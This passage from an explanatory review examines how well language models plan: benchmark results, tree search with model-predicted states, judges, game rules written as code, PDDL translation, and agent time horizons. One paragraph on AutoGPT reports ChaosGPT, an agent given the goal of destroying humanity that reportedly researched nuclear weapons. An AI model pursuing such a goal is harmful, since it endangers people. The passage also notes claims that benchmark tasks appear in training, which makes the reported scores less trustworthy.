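The prompt gave every language model a short, exact and complete description of its world. Someone planning a business has no such description, and would have to rely on the language model's own knowledge of what each action would lead to. The study therefore supports the claim that, given a correct declarative model of a domain, a leading reasoning model can produce plans without domain-specific training, a separate planner or a heuristic designed for each task.

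Corrêa and colleagues think the increase from GPT-4.1's 20 tasks to GPT-5's 205 probably came from training in reasoning, which itself takes compute. The two models may also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the increase exactly how much that training adds.

### Bartenders and corridors

Language models have done less well in other tests, most of which used older or smaller models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 competition problems. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, solved 63.4 per cent. Fast Downward, with up to ten minutes per problem, solved all but two.

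The language models did well at stacking blocks and running lifts. They did badly at planning for a robot bartender, which must track which glasses are clean and what it is holding, and for a household robot with a short reach and objects in its way. Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether the good scores came from reasoning or from solutions in the training data. When o1 failed, it sometimes answered that no plan existed, as it had on PlanBench.

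Some failures on planning benchmarks are less about planning than they seem. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other, and a box between them, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and an answer counted only if it had exactly the right number of moves. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B all became unreliable when the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and almost always failed on the longest corridors.

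The corridor requires no search because only one direction is useful. Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to counting. The map is drawn in text characters, and the language model has to work out how many squares it contains. A small chance of miscounting at each square adds up over a long corridor, as errors do in a learned model. The same problem appeared when GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner did the solving. GPT-5-mini often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem.

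So these failures come from misreading the initial state. In PDDL versions of Sokoban, such as the one Corrêa and colleagues used, every square has a name and the rules state which squares are neighbours, so the model has nothing to count. The corridor results matter for using a language model where the state isn't already written out as a list of facts, but they don't show that the model fails to plan once it has those facts.

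### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar question was the subject of a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.

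The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they broke rules and repeated positions, and they wrote less reasoning once the puzzle was too hard for them to solve. On the easiest puzzles, language models without long reasoning often did better than those with it. The Apple researchers interpreted the results as a breakdown in reasoning, because the models failed to apply a simple pattern that solves the puzzle at any size.

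One objection was that the models failed because they ran out of room to write. The Apple researchers replied that the models failed well within the length limits and made their first wrong move early, typically around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first hundred of about a thousand moves with ten disks.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. A player who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has a real choice, while a Blocksworld problem with a much shorter solution can offer many options at every step. The comment also reports a preliminary test in which several leading models had to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

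The original test mostly measures accuracy over long stretches of routine work, and the comment is right that it doesn't measure how hard it is to find a plan. If a model has a 1 in 40 chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 255 moves right. To succeed half the time, it would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 370 moves.

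However, the program doesn't prove the comment's claim that the models' reasoning was intact. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled the answer, as Kambhampati would expect. In a working planner, a language model that has a correct method doesn't need to carry out each step itself, because a computer can run the program.

Later results have weakened the more general conclusions that people drew from the Apple paper. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan is far beyond the range where the earlier models broke down. Monti and colleagues also found no drop in effort on the Sokoban corridors. The models wrote more as the corridors got longer, often repeating the same step until they reached the limit.

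### Shortest plans

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can also find the shortest plans. Its abstract reports that they match the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", even where classical planners fail, but the detailed results are less striking.

They gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which certain target blocks have to end up in one new tower. In most of the problems, no two target blocks start in the same tower. The length of a shortest plan is then

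$$C=\sum_{b} 2\,d(b)+2(k-1),$$

where $k$ is the number of target blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target block $b$. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each target block except the lowest takes two to stack. If three target blocks have two, three and five blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 24 actions.

| Problems | Number | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | With a shortest plan | Solved by LAMA |
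|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one block in ever taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Collect one block from each of many towers | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| More and taller towers, more target blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Collect two blocks from each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Gemini solved fewer than half the problems in every set. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for the two sets that involve collecting blocks from many towers, but its tables show 14 out of 43 and 18 out of 50. When Gemini solved a problem, its plan was usually as short as possible, except in the last set. LAMA solved fewer problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

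Deadlocks make shortest plans hard to find in Blocksworld, and there are none when every target block has a tower to itself. The planner only has to uncover each target block and then stack these blocks in order, and no choice along the way can make the plan longer. General planners fail on these problems because they don't use this structure and search through far too many combinations. Gemini did use it, whether it inferred the structure or had learned it in training. That is an achievement, but it isn't evidence that language models can solve the hard cases.

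The length of Gemini's reasoning supports this. Gemini wrote about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however many steps that plan had. If it had been comparing many alternative plans, its reasoning should have grown much faster than the length of the plan. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it was probably following a step-by-step procedure, tracing which blocks lay on top of each target and then removing them in turn.

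They also rewrote the problems as operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks or towers. Gemini solved about as many problems as before, though not always the same ones, so it did not depend on the familiar words.

In the last set, each tower holds two target blocks, and the best plan moves some of them directly onto the new tower while uncovering others. Gemini found a shortest plan for only five of these 50 problems. Its other valid plans were mostly 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary, apparently because it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

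## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the planner

When a language model writes a bad plan, it may have mispredicted the result of an action or searched badly despite predicting well. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish these causes, so some researchers have tried to separate them by keeping the same language model and changing only the procedure that chooses actions.

### A perfect simulator as a tool

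In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a perfect world model. Before making a real move, an agent could try it in an exact copy of its environment and see the result. They tested nine models that understand both images and text on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, walking to a target seen through a first-person camera, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

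Each agent worked in three modes. In the first, it didn't know about the copy. In the second, it knew and could use the copy when it liked. In the third, its instructions were to try every action in the copy before taking it. These are the average success rates in the first two modes:

| Language model | Without the copy | With the copy available | Attempts in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
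| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | nearly 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22% |

Access to the copy lowered the average for six of the nine models. The usage rates imply that each model made 684 attempts, so GPT-5's improvement is a few extra successes. GPT-5 did better on the frozen lake (from 0.77 to 0.89) and in Sokoban (from 0.06 to 0.14), but slightly worse at navigating to a target. In the third mode, where agents had to use the copy, the average over all models fell on every task.

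Qian and colleagues examined the cases where the copy changed the result. Agents often went in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. They also tended to test a single guess instead of comparing several options. Attempts with many simulations were less successful than attempts with few, though agents may have run more simulations in harder situations.

A perfect simulator therefore isn't enough to make these models good planners. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much work that would take, because nobody had trained the models to use the simulator and no search algorithm chose which actions to try. The rules also put simulation at a disadvantage. In the published algorithm, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates every action first gets at most half as many real moves. Each simulation also starts from the real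 current state, so the algorithm has no way to simulate a sequence of actions. Looking one action ahead helps only if the agent can tell which resulting state is best, which is most of the difficulty in Sokoban.

Qian and colleagues think that prompting alone will rarely teach a model when to simulate, and they suggest reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did teach Thinker, the Sokoban agent, when to use its own world model, but Thinker was a small network trained on one game at a time.

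### Tree search over a language model's predictions

A search algorithm, rather than the language model, can also decide what to simulate. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced one such method, RAP (Reasoning via Planning). The same language model proposes actions in a given state and predicts the state that each action would lead to. In Blocksworld, it might propose unstacking C from A, then predict that the hand holds C and that A is clear. Monte Carlo tree search decides which branch to extend next and when to go back. The language model makes all the predictions, so the search doesn't interact with the real environment.

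Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, compared RAP with other methods on Blocksworld tasks in which every action had a 20 per cent chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. They ran each method with the same three small language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

| Method | 2 actions needed | 4 actions | 6 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (reason step by step, no search) | 35% | 24% | 12% | 1% |
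| Tree of Thoughts (simpler tree search) | 46% | 26% | 13% | 6% |
| RAP | 95% | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| PlanU | 100% | 84% | 52% | 24% |

Monte Carlo tree search more than doubled the success rate of the bare model at every length, with no change to the model's weights. But RAP still failed on four out of five tasks that needed eight actions, and with Mistral 7B, another of the three models, it solved none of them. The random failures caused some of this. A perfect plan fixed in advance would get through eight actions without a failure only 17 per cent of the time, so an agent has to notice failures and respond to them.

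RAP can also choose badly when outcomes are uncertain, because it samples several predictions of an action's outcome from the language model and keeps only the most frequent one. Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.6. The most frequent outcome of buying B is a profit of 1, so RAP buys B. The fault is in the planner, since RAP would make the same choice even if the language model's probabilities were exactly right.

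PlanU avoids this mistake by keeping a range of possible returns for each action. It also gives extra weight to states that seem new. However, PlanU takes each next state from the environment while it searches, and the language model mainly suggests which actions look promising. PlanU therefore outperforms RAP partly because it uses real outcomes instead of predicted ones. This works in a text game that the agent can restart, but not when an irreversible action has to be planned in advance.

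Search helped less on travel planning, a task closer to everyday life. In 45 problems with random delays, RAP raised the share of required elements in the finished plan from 16 to 22 per cent. Its plans satisfied 4 per cent of the constraints, compared with 2 per cent for chain of thought.

### How accurate the judge has to be

A search has to estimate which partial plans are worth continuing. In Go, the program can eventually check its estimates against the result of the game, but a language model working on an ordinary problem has to rely on its own estimates or another model's.

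Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good that opinion must be. One language model, CodeLlama-13B, proposed solutions to two kinds of problem: turning questions into database queries, and solving school mathematics problems by writing short programs. A second component, the judge, scored the proposals. They compared three ways of using the scores:

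- *Re-ranking* samples a few complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* revises a complete solution for up to ten rounds.
- *Tree search* builds a solution one line or clause at a time, and extends whichever partial solution has the highest score.

The first experiments used simulated judges of known accuracy. Each judge had access to the right answer but reversed its score with a set probability. When the judge was right 80 per cent of the time or less, tree search did worse than both of the simpler methods. At 90 per cent, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them.

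Tree search needs a more accurate judge than re-ranking does because it uses the judge at each step, while re-ranking uses it only on finished solutions. If a solution takes six steps and the search has to choose correctly at each one, a judge with 80 per cent accuracy gets all six right 26 per cent of the time, and one with 90 per cent accuracy does so 53 per cent of the time. A tree search can in principle go back after a mistake, but Chen and colleagues found that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

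Real judges mostly fell short of 90 per cent. Shown one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct one about 76 per cent of the time for database queries and 94 per cent of the time for mathematics. CodeLlama-13B, judging its own kind of output, was right between 49 and 62 per cent of the time. Half of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined in one set of queries were cases in which it had preferred a program that didn't even run. The remedy was to run each program and show the judge the result. On Spider, a standard set of database questions, this had the following effect:

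| Judge | Accuracy of the judge | Solved by re-ranking | Solved by tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| The same, shown the results of running the program | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a judge | 69.7% | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same, shown the results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

CodeLlama-13B solved 62.3 per cent with no judge and no search, so searching with a poor judge was worse than not searching. A better judge helped more than a more elaborate planner. The 90 per cent threshold is approximate, since GPT-3.5-Turbo reached it and tree search still gained nothing over re-ranking. Even with a perfect judge, tree search had an advantage of only five points. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On the harder of the two database question sets, tree search took four to seven minutes per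 question, while re-ranking took less than half a minute.

These figures come from older models, and later ones can be much better judges in some settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, improved greatly on Blocksworld by checking its own plans. But tree search should still depend on the judge with newer models, because that dependence comes from how tree search works. If so, tree search should help most where something other than a language model can check the outcome.

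### Game rules written as code

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, arranged exactly that. Instead of asking a language model to predict each state during the search, they asked it to write the rules of the game as a Python program, once, before play began. The search then used the program. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent plays five complete games at random and records every state, legal move and reward.
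2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in plain English and the records, and writes functions for the legal moves, the result of each move, what each player can see, and the final score.
3. Automatic tests compare the program with the records. If a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and revises the program, until every test passes or it has used up its allowance of calls.
4. A standard Monte Carlo tree search plays the game, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

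When the search reaches a new position, it usually plays ten random games from there to estimate who is winning. That makes 10,000 random games per move. If each game lasts twenty turns, the search needs 200,000 predictions. If a language model made them, as in RAP, they would take more than two days at one second each. Written rules make the same search practical on an ordinary computer.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them before. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, choosing moves with reasoning switched on. In the five games without hidden information, including Connect Four, backgammon and a variant of chess, the search player won more often than Gemini. It was also about as strong as the same search running on the real rules, so errors in the written rules weakened it little or not at all.

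Games with hidden cards are harder, because the planner has to guess what it can't see. Gemini therefore also wrote a function that takes a player's observations and produces a possible history of the game that fits them. The table gives the number of calls to Gemini and the accuracy of the finished programs on new games:

| Game | Calls to Gemini | Moves whose results the program got right | Histories that fitted the observations |
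|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War (new) | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 500 (the limit) | 74.6% | 53.8% |

The search player did at least as well as Gemini in all of these games except Hand of War. Its result in gin rummy is misleading. Gemini never wrote the game's multi-stage scoring correctly, and the search player still did better because Gemini, playing directly, often forfeited by failing to make a valid move in time.

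Adding a planner took few resources here by most measures. The search algorithm was off the shelf and needed no training, and the language model did nothing once play began. In two of the games, Lehrach and colleagues also used a value function, which Gemini wrote as code, and they chose among several versions in a tournament. Value functions helped considerably in one of the two positions in the bargaining game but made no visible difference in most of the others. However, the researchers compared the search player with a language model from 2025 and with a search using the same budget, and neither is an expert. A thousand simulations with random play are enough to beat an opponent that plans poorly. AlphaZero's results in chess depended on a value function and policy trained through billions of searches.

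*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller language models to write programs that serve as world models for games. It makes the same point that tree search can use a new program immediately, without further training, provided the program is correct.

That condition is difficult to check. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the basic result on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that passing tests drawn from random games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to plan with. Random players seldom trigger a rare rule, so a program can leave the rule out and still pass every test. Suppose a player who lines up three particular pieces wins at once. Five random games may never include this, but a capable opponent will aim for it, and a planner whose program lacks the rule won't defend against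 it. So a model written as code, like a learned one, can pass its tests and still be wrong about moves that nobody has tried. But a person can read the code and compare it with the rules.

### PDDL for a classical planner

A language model can also write its world model in PDDL and hand it to a classical planner, which draws on decades of work on heuristics. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that does this from a description in plain English. A planner such as Fast Downward looks for a plan, and checking software reports errors. Differently prompted copies of the language model then revise the PDDL for up to four rounds, in which they fix the syntax, look for missing constraints, or adapt the file to the planner. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PlanBench problems took an average of 2.2 rounds.

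On four sets of PlanBench problems, the average success rates were:

| Language model | Alone | Writing PDDL for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 improved the most, but that result is questionable because, without the classical planner, it scored far below GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model. The amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 was allowed may explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing because it already solved nearly everything. So the classical planner helps most when the language model plans badly but can still describe the problem correctly.

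The system did worse where describing the problem was the hard part. In Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, it raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13 to 34 per cent, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was evidently better at solving long corridors directly than at describing them in PDDL. On scheduling problems, such as finding a meeting time for several people, the planner made little difference to the strongest models. La Malfa and colleagues warn that some of the official answers to those problems are wrong or ambiguous. They also used GPT-5-mini to mark the plans, and its marks for the same set of plans varied by up to 12 percentage points between runs.

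Jiang, Huang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026). They gave three language models the same Blocksworld problems, with 5 to 100 blocks, and asked them either to write a plan or to write the starting position and goal in PDDL. The models received the four rules ready-made. All three models' accuracy at writing plans had fallen to 20 per cent or less at 30 blocks. Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes when writing PDDL, even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model without reasoning training, stayed above 70 per cent on the PDDL task up to 80 blocks, then fell to 30 per cent at 100. Most of its faulty files contained facts that weren't true at the start, and more than half left out part of the goal. When it translated one sentence at a time, it got every problem right.

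However, this comparison overstates how well the combined system planned. The classical planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a PDDL file as a success if it matched the correct file, reasoning that every Blocksworld problem has a solution. For those problems, they showed that the language model could write a correct description, but the system didn't find a plan. A short program could have found one by taking the towers apart and rebuilding them, but in other domains, finding a plan may be most of the work even with a correct description.

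The problems were also easy to state, because each sentence of English matched about one line of PDDL. But people often describe large problems briefly. For example, "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is one sentence of English but tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. When writing PDDL for problems of this kind, even the stronger models sometimes lost more than half their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by asking for a Python program that prints the PDDL. The two stronger models then solved the problems at every size in the main test. On the complex problems, writing the PDDL directly took up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens as writing the program.

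The planner may not be responsible for everything such a system achieves, because the language model may be doing some of the planning as well. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three reasoning models to translate scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld problems into programs, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85 per cent of cases the models worked on the solution anyway before writing the program, and they often reached a complete answer. Usually this was wasted effort, because the program computed the answer again. About 9 per cent of the programs included some or all of the model's own answer, along with any mistakes in it.

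Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the details of each problem with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran. The models could no longer work out the answer, and nearly all of this behaviour disappeared, but the programs were as accurate as before. The division of labour is therefore real, at least for these problems. The behaviour was least common in Blocksworld with PDDL, at only about 4 per cent of the reasoning.

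### Predicting effects and judging what can be reached

With both code and PDDL, a language model supplies the predictions and other software does the search. How much a user gains from this division depends on whether language models are better at predicting than at searching, and whether that gap shrinks as the models improve.

The ACPBench-Hard benchmark tests the parts of planning separately. It has eight types of question, with 130 questions of each type, drawn from 13 PDDL domains. Some types concern a single step. In the three-block problem, the question could be which actions are possible now, or what will be true after the hand unstacks C from A. Other types concern all possible futures, such as whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become possible, or which facts are landmarks, meaning facts that must be true at some point in every plan.

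Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the questions to language models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered directly, after written reasoning, or with a set of files for keeping track of a search. To find out whether the questions measure one skill or several, they borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly is

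$$p=\sigma(\theta-b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The version that fitted best gives each model two abilities and each question two difficulties, and multiplies the results:

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2).$$

Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and raising the first to 0.99 lifts it only to about 0.30.

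Huang and colleagues inferred what the two abilities are from which questions were hard on which scale, because the formula doesn't define them. Questions about possible actions, their effects and the validity of plans were hard mainly on the first scale, and questions about reachability and landmarks mainly on the second. The first ability rose steeply with model size, and written reasoning raised it further. The second barely changed with model size, fell slightly with written reasoning, and fell further with the search files.

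The first ability is close to what a world model needs, and the second is close to what a planner has to find out by searching. This evidence suggests that a larger language model becomes a better world model without becoming much better at working out what follows from its predictions. That supports the view that planning is a separate difficulty. Theory gives a reason to expect this gap, because working out the effect of one action means applying one rule, while deciding whether a fact can ever become true is PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

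Although the second ability is flat in the fitted formula, the scores themselves did improve. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57 per cent of the questions about reachable facts correctly, compared with an average of about 29 per cent for all the models. In the formula, such improvements appear as gains in the first ability. The two-ability version also predicted held-out answers only slightly better than the one-ability version, with 86.1 per cent correct against 84.7. A model with 27 billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards, and Huang and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on unfamiliar planning domains make that plausible, since it could hardly have solved so many tasks without some ability to tell what it could reach.

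When Qwen3.5-27B received a complete and correct list of the reachable states, its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent. An incomplete list made it do worse than no list. Even the complete list raised its score on questions about which actions can ever become possible only from 7 to 10 per cent, and didn't help with landmarks, so enumerating the states can't be the whole difficulty. The same model correctly judged whether plans were valid 93 per cent of the time. That is above the accuracy at which Chen and colleagues found tree search worthwhile, although they tested different problems.

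Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B write programs to explore the states for it, much as Gemini wrote programs for games. This lowered its score on reachable facts to 35 per cent, mainly because the programs often misstated the problem and so explored the wrong states. In the 325 of 1,040 cases where a program explored the right states, the final answer was always correct. With written reasoning alone, the model correctly answered only 70 per cent of the reachability and landmark questions among those cases.

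## What it has cost to turn language models into agents

Since 2023, developers have been trying to turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Their efforts amount to an uncontrolled test of whether a good predictor needs only a small addition to be able to plan. The models, their training and the software around them all changed at once, so the results don't show how much planning alone required. But the first agents added almost nothing to the language model and later ones added a good deal, so comparing them gives some idea of what the first ones lacked.

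### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was close to the "main loop" that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky twelve years earlier. The user gave the agent a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals, and the program did roughly this:

```
repeat:
    command = GPT-4(objective, list of tools, memory)
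    result = run(command)
    memory = memory + command + result
until command is "finish"
```

Auto-GPT's tools let it browse the web and manage files. The loop that called GPT-4 never compared the likely results of different commands, so any planning had to come from GPT-4 itself. Users hoped Auto-GPT would write software and do market research. One of them used it to build ChaosGPT, which had the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people.

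AutoGPT often got stuck repeating subtasks because it lost track of having done them. It also made up facts, and since no one checked its work between steps, one mistake led to another. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited amount of text that GPT-4 could take in at once. Failed runs also cost money, because OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per thousand tokens GPT-4 read and 6 cents per thousand it wrote. At those rates, a run of 50 steps, each reading 6,000 tokens and writing 500, would have cost $10.50.

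The loop was as trivial as Tallinn expected, but it didn't produce a competent agent. But GPT-4 wasn't a good world model. On PlanBench it correctly predicted the result of a list of actions less than a third of the time, so its failure as an agent doesn't show that planning is hard to add to a good world model.

### From minutes to a working week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how far agents have come since then. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to language models equipped with tools and a loop. For each model it fits a curve of the form

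$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the model's chance of success, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the last section, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR (2026) gave these values in January:

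| Language model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

That is a ninetyfold increase in under three years, although a correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. By May the best models had become too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) relays a report in *AI Can Now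 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and that it couldn't rule out a cut of 60 per cent. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies train their models on these kinds of task. If so, some of the increase in horizons comes from practice in one area and wouldn't carry over to planning in general.

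METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because each comes with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the tasks that staff at Google and OpenAI give to agents. He estimates that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, gives 4 hours at the same success rate. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

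Agents have also improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. They did best at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

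### What changed

The software loop explains little of the increase in METR's measurements, because METR gave GPT-4 a loop and tools as well. METR also ran five models on the same tasks in two harnesses (the ordinary software that supplies a model's tools, memory and loop). Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164 minutes, GPT-4o fell from 9 to 6, and the other three changed by less than a fifth. These differences are small compared with a ninetyfold increase. Both harnesses were competent, though, and a bad one can lower performance far more.

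Longer reasoning contributed much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it doesn't write out any reasoning first. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, and the tasks weren't METR's. But the difference between half an hour and a working week suggests that most of Astra's time horizon comes from writing, acting and looking at the results. Half an hour is also impressive, since GPT-4 managed only a few minutes with a loop and tools. Better base models and better training must account for most of that improvement, but the test can't separate their effects.

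The new kind of training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same training that produced the reasoning models which did so well on planning benchmarks. The method used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that its developer released in January 2025, is simple enough to state in full. The language model writes 16 answers to a question, a program gives each a reward $r_i$ (say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), and each answer then gets the score

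$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one –0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that question. The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before training can make it succeed often. MuZero had the same problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

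### The price of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek is unusual in having published what both parts of its model cost. The base model was DeepSeek-V3, whose costs appear in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the figures for R1 in *Nature*. Both assume that renting one H800 graphics processor costs $2 an hour:

| | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
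| R1-Zero (a first version, trained by reinforcement learning alone) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| All the R1 work | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The added training cost about 5 per cent as much as the base model. It raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. If mathematics is a fair guide to planning, this is the best evidence from language models that the planner is cheap. By contrast, AlphaZero was given its world model, and nearly all of its computation went into learning to choose moves.

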